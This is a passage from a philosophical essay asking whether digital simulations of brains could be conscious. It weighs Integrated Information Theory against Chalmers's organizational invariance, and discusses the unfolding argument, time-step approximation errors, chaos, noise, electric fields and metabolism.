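IIT gives a different answer because it counts only effects within the group. If the group is the four data registers, P′ affects Q′ only after several updates and only through the multiplexer and the buffers, which are outside the group. When we hold those fixed, P′ no longer affects Q′. Similarly, if an engineer froze register R1 and words 200 to 202 in the three-unit program, switching A off would never affect B.

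If we enlarge the group to include the rest of the machine, it contains parts that influence others without being influenced in return, such as a clock that ticks regardless of what the registers hold, or a program that the machine reads but never rewrites. Either one reduces φₛ to zero for the whole group. An engineer might get around this by adding a little feedback to the clock, so the exact zero probably matters less than the bottleneck, the narrow route through which all the influences have to pass.

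The remaining possibility is to analyze the computer at a coarser grain. Suppose we treated the four data registers as the units, read them once every eight updates, and let the rest of the computer run between readings. Their transition table would then be identical to that of PQRS. IIT calculates φₛ and Φ from a transition table and a current state, so both values and the whole cause-effect structure would also be the same.

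IIT's proponents don't allow this, because a macro unit has to be integrated within itself, and the registers all depend on the same machinery, which can't belong to four units at once. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still fails to reproduce the target's structure at coarser grains. They explain that the computer's genuine units don't correspond to the function it performs, and that the bottlenecks prevent it from forming a complex with high Φ.

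So Chalmers and the proponents of IIT can agree about what would happen if someone switched P′ off, froze the multiplexer, rewrote the program or intervened on this computer in any other way. They disagree about which of these interventions should go into the table. The calculation shows that the computer lacks the target's cause-effect structure in IIT's sense, but not that it lacks the target's causal topology, because causal topology ignores how the links between parts work.

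The double dissociation can also be read in two ways. Replacing PQRS with WXYZ changed which registers depend on which others, and interventions on the registers would reveal this. Yet the value of IIT's measure barely changed. One could conclude that those dependencies are superficial, or that the measure fails to capture some real causal structure.

Some of IIT's proponents would reject this even-handed description because they think only a complex exists as a single thing. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, write that a simulation specifies no causal structure because it is virtual. Tononi and colleagues hold that a computer simulating someone's brain would not genuinely exist or cause anything. But they also define physical existence as the power to affect things and be affected, which an observer can establish by manipulating and observing. A word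 of memory that holds a simulated neuron's voltage meets that definition. To deny that the neuron-level pattern exists, they must appeal to integration and exclusion, so their denial is a consequence of the theory and not independent evidence for it.

The further conclusion that the computer lacks the target's experience also depends on the theory's claim that experience is identical to cause-effect structure. Someone might accept φₛ as a useful measure of how unified a machine is and still doubt that it has anything to do with experience.

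### From four units to a brain

The claims about simulated brains are less secure than the figures for PQRS. Tononi and Koch wrote in 2014 that computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". Albantakis and Tononi wrote that a physical computer would "likely" break down into many parts, whatever software it ran, but they concluded that it would be unconscious. In 2024, Findlay and colleagues claimed only that a computer could simulate our behaviour without our experience, "possibly even" by simulating our neurons.

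In principle, an engineer could enlarge the 117-unit computer, keeping the same architecture, until it could simulate any target. Marshall and colleagues argue that the result would still hold, because the features that fragment the computer would persist at every size. That is plausible for such a machine, but nobody could build one that simulates a brain, because its table would be impossibly large, like the Number Mapper's.

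Practical simulations store connections and calculate their effects instead. They still pass every interaction through processors, so the bottleneck argument may well apply to them too. In CerebroSim, each core handled about 7,700 neurons on average, so interactions passed through many narrow routes instead of one. The machine might fragment just as badly, but this is a guess from its general design, because nobody has calculated it.

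Nobody is likely to do this calculation soon. Albantakis explains that an exact calculation is feasible only for very small networks, because the numbers of states, groups and cuts all grow exponentially with the number of units. Even 117 units form about 1.7 × 10³⁵ groups. Marshall and colleagues say they could use shortcuts in their analysis because the computer had bottlenecks. Hardware without bottlenecks would be much harder to analyse, and they propose to develop approximations for it.

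Researchers also can't calculate φₛ for a cortex, so they have to infer from indirect evidence that it contains a large complex. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but isn't essential for experience. In IIT, the explanation is that the cerebellum has separate modules and mostly one-way circuits. During some seizures, the cortex is highly active but its neurons fire together, leaving few distinct states, and consciousness may disappear. Clinicians can also stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of its electrical response. Marshall and colleagues report that this measure reliably separates conscious from unconscious states in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury.

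These findings support a connection between integration and consciousness in people. They are weaker evidence about computers, because sleep, anaesthesia and seizures also disrupt what the brain does. If experience depended on causal topology, we would also expect it to disappear in these states.

### Who chooses the units?

Kanai and Ma agree with IIT's proponents that the structure behind an experience must belong to the system itself, but argue that the proponents apply this principle inconsistently. When the proponents analyse a simulation, they first classify the machine as a digital computer and take its hardware elements as the units. Kanai and Ma consider this choice, too, to be imposed from outside the system. A unit intrinsic to the system might instead combine several hardware variables, and IIT could in principle use such units.

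The encrypted network from the previous section may be an example of what they have in mind. Unit A's state was defined by whether the stored bit and the key bit differed. That combination follows the network's rules at every step, even though each bit looks erratic on its own.

IIT has a partial answer, because its procedure compares many groupings at many grains and picks one by calculation, rather than leaving the observer to decide that transistors or logic gates are the right units. But the search needs a starting set of units. Tononi and colleagues say these should ideally be the smallest units that can affect anything, whereas the 117 units in the study are idealized on-off components, far larger than electrons or atoms.

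More freedom would also create a problem for Kanai and Ma. If any mixture of variables can be a unit, the four scattered numbers that stood for "A is on" in the Number Mapper might qualify. Kanai and Ma leave open which set of units is the intrinsic one and acknowledge that IIT has a more developed method for extracting structure.

Their other reply is to give up exclusion. If a system can have experiences at more than one grain, a simulation could have one at the grain of its simulated neurons even if its hardware contained a complex with a higher score. That would fit Chalmers's view that a computer running two suitable programs could have two minds. But they would also have to give up the rule that macro units must be integrated within themselves, because the simulated neurons wouldn't qualify as units under that rule.

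The introspective case for exclusion seems weak. A person can tell that their own experience has certain contents and no others, but they can't tell from this whether part of their brain has a separate experience they can't access. Without exclusion, though, a single head might contain a vast number of overlapping subjects, because the brain minus any one neuron is also a highly integrated system. Kanai and Ma claim only that the conclusion about simulations depends on the postulate, not that they have refuted it.

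### Replacing neurons under IIT

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan uses variations on the thought experiment of gradually replacing neurons to criticise IIT's rejection of functionalism. He challenges the claim that even a flawless digital simulation of a brain would lack consciousness.

The thought experiment poses much the same problem for IIT as for biological naturalism. IIT implies that if a person's brain gradually turned into a conventional computer running a perfect simulation, nearly all their experience would have disappeared by the end, though they would go on describing it exactly as before.

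Exclusion may also make the loss sudden. Suppose each change to the hardware slightly lowers φₛ for the whole brain. The whole brain remains the complex as long as its φₛ is higher than that of any of its parts. Once a part has a higher φₛ, the whole is no longer a complex, and the single experience becomes several small ones. A tiny physical change could then have a large effect on experience, which Chalmers found implausible when he considered replacing a single neuron.

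IIT's proponents are unlikely to change their view, because they never expected experience to follow function. They predict that changing the connections within a complex can alter experience even if activity stays the same, and Albantakis says researchers can test this in people. But such a test relies on the subject reporting that something looks different. In the replacement case the reports never change, so someone who accepts IIT must say the reports have become false.

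That is awkward for a theory that begins with introspection. A perfect simulation of Tononi would write down the same five features of experience, insist that they were beyond doubt, and derive the same theory from them. According to that theory, the simulation would have no unified experience to introspect. This isn't a contradiction, since the features are meant to hold only of experiences, but Schwitzgebel's doubt about trusting the subject's reports applies to these statements too.

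### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog turned a similar thought into a general objection in *The unfolding argument* (2019). Its target is any theory that makes consciousness depend on causal structure instead of on what a system does. For IIT, it goes roughly like this:

1. For any network with feedback, there is a feedforward network, with no loops, that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
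2. IIT assigns zero integrated information to every feedforward network, so it can't be conscious.
3. Scientists judge whether a subject is conscious from reports and other behaviour, which are outputs.
4. The two networks would give the same reports in every experiment, so no experiment could confirm that only one of them was conscious.

Doerig and his co-authors conclude that theories of this sort are either false or outside science. If we trust the feedforward network's reports, the theory is wrong about that network. If we don't, we have no good reason to trust the reports that supported the theory.

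An engineer unfolds a network by building a new copy of all its units for each time step and connecting each copy to the next. No connection leads back to an earlier copy, because a neuron's later state is in a different physical unit from its earlier state. The fly simulation takes 10,000 steps per simulated second, so unfolding one second of it would need about 1.7 billion units. Unfolding removes loops from the machine itself, whereas we removed a loop only from a diagram when we earlier treated A at one step and A at the next as two variables.

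IIT's proponents accept the first step. Albantakis and Tononi use it in their own argument, citing a 1965 theorem to show that a system without feedback can in general perform any computation, though perhaps not in practice. They take this to illustrate that systems can do the same thing but differ in what they are.

Defenders of integrated information theory deny that a theory of consciousness must be testable on the unfolded network itself. Albantakis says that we can validate such theories only in healthy adults, who know that they are conscious and can report it, and then extend the best explanation to harder cases. Scientists reason this way about other things they can't observe directly. But every human brain is full of feedback, so evidence from people may not tell us whether feedback matters in itself or only because brains happen to use it to do their work.

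The unfolding argument gives Chalmers no advantage over IIT. An unfolded brain would behave like the original but wouldn't share its causal topology, because it would have thousands of separate units where the brain had one neuron. The principle of organizational invariance therefore doesn't determine whether the unfolded brain would be conscious. If only behaviour counts as evidence, the claim that fine-grained organization matters more than behaviour is also untestable. Only theories that make consciousness depend solely on inputs and outputs avoid this problem, and Chalmers rejects them because they imply that giant lookup tables would be conscious.

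The unfolding argument challenges the inference from causal structure to experience. It does not affect the calculation for the 117-unit computer, which is not a feedforward system.

### One system built three ways

Kanai and Ma think interventions can do what tests of behaviour can't. Their example has two on-off variables, *x* and *y*, an input *u*, and these rules:

```
next x = y
next y = 1 if exactly one of x and u is 1, otherwise 0
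output = x
```

Suppose it starts with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 and receives the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0:

| Step | *x* (output) | *y* | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | |

An engineer could build this system in three ways:

- The recurrent version has one register for *x* and one for *y*, and rewrites both at every step.
- The unfolded version has ten separate nodes, from *x*₀ and *y*₀ to *x*₄ and *y*₄, and sets each of them only once.
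- The lookup table stores one output for every possible sequence of up to four inputs, which makes 31 entries.

For the first four inputs, no external test can tell the three apart. If the first input is 1 instead of 0, for instance, they all give 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. A recording would still give 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, since it stores the outputs for only one sequence of inputs.

Interventions on *y* separate the three:

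| Intervention | Resulting outputs | Recurrent version | Unfolded version | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set *y* to 0 at step 1 only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | change one register once | change node *y*₁ | change 10 of the 31 entries |
| Hold *y* at 1 from step 1 onwards | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | hold one register | hold *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and *y*₄ | put 1 in all 28 entries for two or more inputs |

The lookup table fails both tests, because it has no part that behaves as *y* does. As with the Number Mapper, an engineer has to consult the original rules to find which entries to alter. Holding *y* fixed distinguishes the recurrent version from the unfolded one, but a single brief change doesn't, since each version represents *y* at step 1 in exactly one place. One stuck register in the recurrent version affects everything that follows, whereas the engineer has to fix the later nodes of the unfolded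 version separately. Fixing only *y*₁ at 1 changes nothing in this run, because it was already 1.

Kanai and Ma conclude that the recurrent version realizes the system's internal organization and the other two do not. IIT implies the same about the unfolded version, because that version has no feedback. But Kanai and Ma allow the registers to be ordinary memory cells controlled by a clock, whereas under IIT such cells wouldn't count as units of a single complex merely because they follow the right rules.

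The test for persistence also gives an awkward result, because some programs fail it even though they reuse their memory and so aren't unfolded networks. In the version of the three-unit network where two sets of words take turns, an engineer has to fix two words to hold A on, so the program fails the test, much as it would fail Shiller's continuity constraint.

The interventions don't fully answer Doerig and his co-authors. They show that the three versions differ internally, which is already clear from the designs, but not whether the difference matters to experience. Kanai and Ma deliberately leave that question open.

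### Hardware whose units interact as neurons do

IIT doesn't require living tissue for consciousness. Albantakis and Tononi say that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it satisfied all the theory's postulates and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's. The objection is to machines that route everything through a few central parts. Two machines running the same simulation could therefore differ in experience if one gives each neuron its own circuit and the other doesn't.

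The replacement chips in Chalmers's thought experiment have the right connections, but under IIT a chip must also be integrated within itself to count as one macro unit. A chip's internal workings therefore matter for IIT, though not for Chalmers's argument. A chip that is a tiny conventional computer, with its own clock, program and registers, might fragment in the same way as the 117-unit machine. A brain made of such chips would then lack units at the level of neurons.

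Neuromorphic hardware raises the same question. Some chips give each neuron its own analog circuit. In others, a small digital core updates many neurons in turn, so the neurons still share a processor, though on a smaller scale than in a conventional computer. Marshall and colleagues plan to analyse a model of a neuromorphic computer while it simulates a simple target system. They also want to add controlled randomness to both systems, because they think a system can have alternatives of its own only if its behaviour isn't fully determined. They expect one of three results: the hardware may have little cause-effect structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or a rich structure that matches it.

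## How fine must the simulation be, and can discrete steps stand in for continuous tissue?

The simulations described so far started from a given set of parts, whether three relays or a fly's neurons. Simulating a person's brain requires choosing the parts first. The model could have one variable for each region, neuron, ion channel or molecule, and the brain has a different causal topology at each of these levels of detail.

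Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to capture what causes the brain's behaviour, and he expects the level of neurons, or a coarser one, to be enough. A finer grain makes the principle of organizational invariance safer, because fewer systems then share a brain's organization and those that do are more alike. But showing that a computer shares that organization also becomes harder.

### Too coarse and too fine

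Suppose we describe the three-unit network only by how many of its units are on. The states (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) both have one unit on, but the first leads to a state with two units on and the second to a state with one. The count alone isn't enough to predict the next count, because that also depends on which unit is on.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth describes ways to test for this kind of gap. A level of description is causally closed if interventions at that level determine, as far as anything does, what happens there next, so finer detail would not improve the prediction. The full list of units is closed in this sense, but the count is not. Engineers design computers to have closed levels, which is why programmers can ignore transistors. Brains evolved without any such design, so Seth warns against assuming that any level of the brain is closed.

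He gives the example of Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to design computer chips. Some of the chips worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to fix by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. A simulation based on the circuit diagram alone would get these chips wrong, but one that also included distances and temperature might not.

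*On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, by Milinkovic and Aru, presents evidence that the brain's levels are not separate. Milinkovic and his colleagues measured how much large-scale summaries of brain activity depend on the activity they summarise. The dependence was stronger in waking people than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, though ketamine sometimes preserved or increased it. It was high in the first, drowsy stage of sleep, and lower in deep sleep and REM sleep.

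The REM result makes it harder to tie this dependence to consciousness, because people often have vivid dreams in REM sleep. The findings still suggest that a model made only of large-scale summaries would miss something that affects a waking brain. They don't show that a model of individual neurons would miss it too, since the neurons may be the finer detail that the summaries lack.

Even a closed description can omit part of the organization, as happened when the merged demon's three-position flag left out unit B.

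The opposite mistake is to demand too much detail. If causal topology were defined only at the molecular level, no two brains would share one, and even a single person's brain would change topology within hours. We couldn't use the principle of organizational invariance to explain why two people have similar headaches.

### What a time step gets wrong

A digital simulation must also divide time into steps of some size. When a neuron receives no input, its voltage moves smoothly back towards its resting value. The fly model's time constant is 20 milliseconds, so the voltage's distance from rest shrinks to about 36.8 percent of its starting value in that time.

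A simple way to simulate this is Euler's method. The program works out how fast the voltage is falling at the start of a step, then assumes that it keeps falling at that rate until the end. In reality the fall slows down as the voltage approaches rest, so the program subtracts slightly too much. If *v* is the distance from rest, then for a step of 0.1 milliseconds:

```
exact:  next v = e^(−0.1/20) × v ≈ 0.99501 × v
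Euler:  next v = (1 − 0.1/20) × v = 0.995 × v
```

The small errors add up over many steps, as this table shows for a voltage that starts at a distance of 1 from rest:

| Length of step | Factor per step | Distance from rest after 20 ms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1179 |
| 1 ms | 0.95 | 0.3585 | 0.0094 |
| 0.1 ms | 0.995 | 0.3670 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 ms | 0.9995 | 0.3678 | 0.0001 |
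| Exact | | 0.3679 | |

Making the step ten times shorter makes the error roughly ten times smaller. With steps longer than 40 milliseconds, the method fails, and the simulated voltage swings above and below its resting value by larger and larger amounts.

With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the error is tiny. If a neuron in the fly model starts 7 millivolts above rest, its simulated voltage is about 0.006 millivolts too low after 20 milliseconds, roughly a seventh of what a single synapse contributes. Because the equation is so simple, the program could also avoid this error by multiplying the voltage's distance from rest by the exact decay factor at each step. The stored values would then match the true curve at the end of every step, apart from rounding.

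A program can still lose the order of spikes within a step. Suppose that in a simple model, neuron C is 1 millivolt below its threshold. A spike from A instantly raises its voltage by 2 millivolts, and a spike from B instantly lowers it by 2. If A's spike arrives 0.02 milliseconds into a step and B's arrives at 0.07, C fires before B's spike reaches it. If B's spike arrives first, C drops to 3 millivolts below its threshold, and A's spike then raises it only to 1 below, so C doesn't fire. A program that adds up all the input for the step gets zero in both cases, so the simulated C never fires.

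Steps of 0.01 milliseconds would separate these two spikes, but not two that arrived even closer together. The program could instead store each spike's arrival time and process the spikes in order, however close they were. Real neurons take time to respond to a spike, so such small differences in timing will usually matter less. But some circuits need very fine timing. People can tell which side a sound comes from when it reaches one ear only about 10 microseconds before the other, which is a tenth of the fly simulation's step.

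Dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input, can also respond to the order of signals. Milinkovic and Aru call this process non-Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends on more than the step before. A CSA can still model it, even though a CSA's next state depends only on its present state and inputs. A dendrite can respond to an earlier signal only if that signal left a physical trace, such as a lingering charge or a change in the dendrite's chemistry. The model can include that trace in its present state, just as the fly simulation includes the spikes still in transit.

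### Real numbers, differential equations and noise

Chalmers considers the objection that a CSA captures only discrete organization, when the mind might depend on something continuous. He points out that the components of a CSA could take real-number values. A physical system would then need quantities that varied in the same way to implement it. This automaton would still move in steps, so he also considers replacing its transition rules with differential equations, which describe how each quantity changes from instant to instant. He thinks that whether to call the result computation is largely a question of terminology.

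Discrete and continuous formalisms don't combine easily. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* points out that an instruction such as "if *x* is above 0, do this; otherwise, do that" requires a sudden switch, which breaks the continuity of the process. The fly model has such a rule, which resets a neuron's voltage to rest when the voltage passes the threshold. In living tissue, a spike is a very fast but smooth rise and fall in voltage.

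These extensions would let Chalmers say that an analog machine has a brain's continuous organization. They don't let him say this of an ordinary computer, which stores a limited number of digits and changes them in steps. If the brain's causal topology is strictly continuous, a digital simulation can only approximate it, and the second step of his argument, that some CSA specifies this topology, is false as he states it.

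Chalmers's main reply is that the approximation captures everything important. A discrete model can match a continuous process to any accuracy we choose, and he finds it implausible that the mind depends on the tenth decimal place of some quantity, because random disturbances in living tissue would destroy such precision. The simulation might not do exactly what a particular brain does on a particular occasion, but it would do something the brain could have done if its background noise had been slightly different. He thinks a defender of artificial intelligence doesn't need to claim more than this.

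This reply is persuasive about rounding, but noise does not cancel an error that always goes in the same direction. Euler's method always makes a decaying voltage fall too fast, which could change neurons' average firing rate. At the end of each step, the simulated neuron's decaying voltage exactly matches that of a continuous neuron with a time constant of 19.95 milliseconds instead of 20. Neurons of the same type in one animal differ by much more than that, so the simulated neuron is well within the normal range.

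Because the match is now only approximate, Chalmers must also assume, as Kanai and Ma's approximate theorem does, that small differences in organization make at most small differences to experience. Ordinary variation among neurons supports this assumption for differences like those Euler's method introduces, but not for the difference between continuous and stepwise change.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose differences in some brain circuit doubled every 10 milliseconds. An error in the tenth decimal place would grow ten-billionfold in about a third of a second. Storing ten more decimal places would delay the divergence by only another third of a second. With enough digits, a simulation could match such a circuit to any accuracy for a fixed time, but no fixed number of digits would keep the two matched indefinitely.

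Chalmers can accept that the simulation will diverge from the brain, because noise would make the brain diverge from an exact copy of itself just as quickly. The simulation only has to behave in a way the brain might have. But the fact that a system is chaotic and noisy doesn't guarantee that a simulation of it will meet this condition.

For example, a process might repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1 and drop any whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. For almost all starting values, the number wanders over the whole range forever. If a computer stores the number as 24 binary digits after the point, each doubling moves every digit one place to the left and puts a 0 at the right-hand end. After 24 steps, every digit is 0 and the number never changes again, which would almost never happen in the real process.

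Adding noise fixes the problem. If the program puts a random digit at the right-hand end at every step, the number keeps wandering as it should. So Chalmers's reply is sound if the simulation has its own noise of roughly the right size and kind, or if someone has checked that it behaves properly without noise. He already allows for probabilistic automata, whose rules give the probability of each next state.

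Most programs get their random digits from a fixed calculation, so a critic might object that the noise isn't truly random. As Seth points out, a digital computer can reproduce the distribution of a random process but not any specific instance of it. If genuine chance matters, an engineer can connect the computer to a circuit that measures thermal noise, without needing a brain or an analog computer.

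### Does continuity matter in itself?

The argument from noise assumes that continuity could matter only through its effects on what the system does. Milinkovic and Aru disagree with this assumption. They accept that digital systems can approximate continuous processes, but they think it matters that living brains actually have them.

Someone who holds this view could still accept that the mind is a computation but insist that the computation is analog, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) notes in its classification of objections to digital consciousness. The paper also separates objections that the right structure would be hard to realize digitally from objections that it would be impossible. Shorter steps reduce the problem if continuity matters only because it affects behaviour, but they can't solve it if continuity matters in itself.

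A computer's hardware changes continuously, since the voltage in a transistor passes through every value between the one that counts as 0 and the one that counts as 1. A defender of continuity should therefore require more than continuous hardware, namely that some continuous quantity play the role of the neuron's voltage. The computer has no such quantity, because the stored number that represents the neuron's voltage jumps from one value to the next.

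Brains are less continuous than they appear, though. The charge on a neuron's membrane consists of whole ions. In a fairly large neuron, with a typical capacitance of 100 picofarads, moving one singly charged ion across the membrane changes the voltage by about 1.6 nanovolts. Near −52 millivolts, the common 32-bit floating-point format represents voltages in steps of about 3.8 nanovolts, the effect of just over two ions. Ion channels are also mostly either open or closed, and synapses release transmitters in packets.

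That leaves continuity in time, along with continuous fields and movements. Someone might object that a simulation is like a film, in which nothing moves however many frames there are per second. On this view, only the continuous brain would have experience, even if a simulation's steps were so short that it differed from the brain by far less than the brain's own noise. Consciousness would also depend on whether physical time is continuous, which nobody knows.

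### Signals that do not travel along wires

Many of the biological features that critics cite are reasons to add variables to the model. Milinkovic and Aru point out that some neurons never spike and instead signal with smoothly varying voltages called graded potentials. Experiments in the 1990s found that these can carry more bits per second than spikes. This is a good objection to models that reduce every neuron to on or off, but a weaker one to digital simulation, because stored digits can represent a signal that carries a limited number of bits per second.

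They also cite evidence that the need to save energy shapes a neuron's ion channels. Some neurons that don't need to fire quickly adjust their potassium channels, which reduces the energy each spike uses. This helps explain how a neuron came to respond as it does, but a simulation can copy the response without using the same amount of energy. If the channels keep adjusting, the model also needs variables for the number of channels and the neuron's energy supply.

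A simulation needs another kind of variable for chemicals that spread through tissue. Besides nitric oxide, Seth mentions dopamine and noradrenaline, which act over large areas of the brain. Cao objected that a silicon replacement would have to detect nitric oxide in too many places to be feasible. A complete simulation could divide the brain into small cubes, store the concentration in each and let some of the chemical pass to neighbouring cubes at every step. With cubes 10 micrometres wide, a human brain would need about a trillion of them, which is fewer than the synapses that CerebroSim handled.

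Electric fields are more interesting because they change what counts as a connection. Neurons produce fields that slightly alter how easily other neurons fire, even when no synapse joins them. In the simplest model of tissue, a current *I* that flows out of a neuron at one point produces this voltage at a distance *r*, where *σ* is the conductivity of the tissue:

```
voltage = I / (4πσr)
```

A program can add up these voltages at each neuron and include the total in its next update. But every neuron then affects every other, so the fly's 11.75 million connections would become nearly 30 billion, most of them extremely weak.

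Fields also complicate Chalmers's claim that stretching a system preserves its causal topology. If neurons affect one another through fields, stretching a brain moves them apart and weakens some of their influences, so the pattern of interaction changes. A simulation stores the distances as numbers, which stretching the computer would not change.

Some people make the stronger claim that the brain's electromagnetic field itself is the physical basis of consciousness. A computer has a field too, but its shape depends on the layout of the chips and not on the simulated neurons, and adding variables to the simulation won't change that. If this theory is right, two systems could have the same causal topology and different experiences, so the principle of organizational invariance would be false.

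### Rhythms and metabolism

The combined activity of many neurons produces large-scale electrical rhythms. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) describes several views of what these rhythms do. They might be a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. They might help keep the brain's activity under control without contributing to what a person thinks or feels. Or they might do more, though he admits this is not easy to show.

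A simulation can leave out the brain's rhythms if they are only a by-product of neural activity, but if they keep that activity under control, it needs them or something else that does the same job. A detailed enough model of neurons and fields should produce the rhythms without any extra variables, since they consist of the neurons' combined activity. According to the introduction to Godfrey-Smith's *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he thinks consciousness arises from electrical oscillations across the membranes of living cells, and that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them. On this view, a simulation that only computes numbers that rise and fall in the same rhythm would presumably not reproduce the oscillations.

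Metabolism raises the same issue. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith tries to explain subjective experience as arising in cognitive processes embedded in a living body's metabolism. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which found that some spikes may protect neurons from a build-up of reactive oxygen species, harmful by-products of metabolism. Seth concludes that we can't separate a neuron's firing from the work of keeping the neuron alive.

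A model that ignored these chemicals would get the timing of some spikes wrong, but modellers could include their levels as variables that affect when each neuron fires. Seth also discusses Nick Lane's proposal that electromagnetic fields from mitochondria influence synapses and firing. If they do, modellers could include the fields in the same way. Lane suggests that anaesthetics work by disrupting the mitochondrial processes that generate these fields. If he is right, a simulation without mitochondria would respond wrongly to anaesthetics, and modellers would have a reason to add mitochondria.

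This would not satisfy Seth. He distinguishes a weak form of dependence on biology, in which consciousness needs functional properties that only certain materials can provide, from a strong form, in which it depends on the living material itself, and he leans towards the strong form. Living cells constantly rebuild their own parts and maintain the boundary between themselves and their surroundings, a process called autopoiesis. In a simulated cell, variables for proteins can affect variables for other proteins, but the memory chips that store them don't make or repair themselves.

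Seth allows that properties that seem to belong to the material may turn out to be organization at a finer grain. Chalmers could accommodate those properties, since a simulation could include the finer grain too. This does not extend to autopoiesis, because it involves parts that physically produce other parts, whereas causal topology covers only how the states of parts depend on one another. A simulation can reproduce all those dependencies without building anything. Self-production, like digestion, is therefore not an organizational invariant, and anyone who thinks that experience requires it has to reject the principle of organizational invariance.

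*Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that simulated variables aren't metabolism or bodily regulation, but points out that this difference alone doesn't show that consciousness needs biology. A critic has to explain why experience depends on cells rebuilding themselves, and not only on how that rebuilding affects neurons' responses. Seth's explanation is that perception and emotion grew out of the work of staying alive. But even if they did, that might explain only why brains acquired their organization.

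If what matters is that a system regulates itself to keep going, discrete steps need not be an obstacle. Seth notes that a robot could really need energy and need to keep its structure intact, and could regulate itself to meet those needs. He thinks it would still lack autopoiesis, because it would not produce its own parts.
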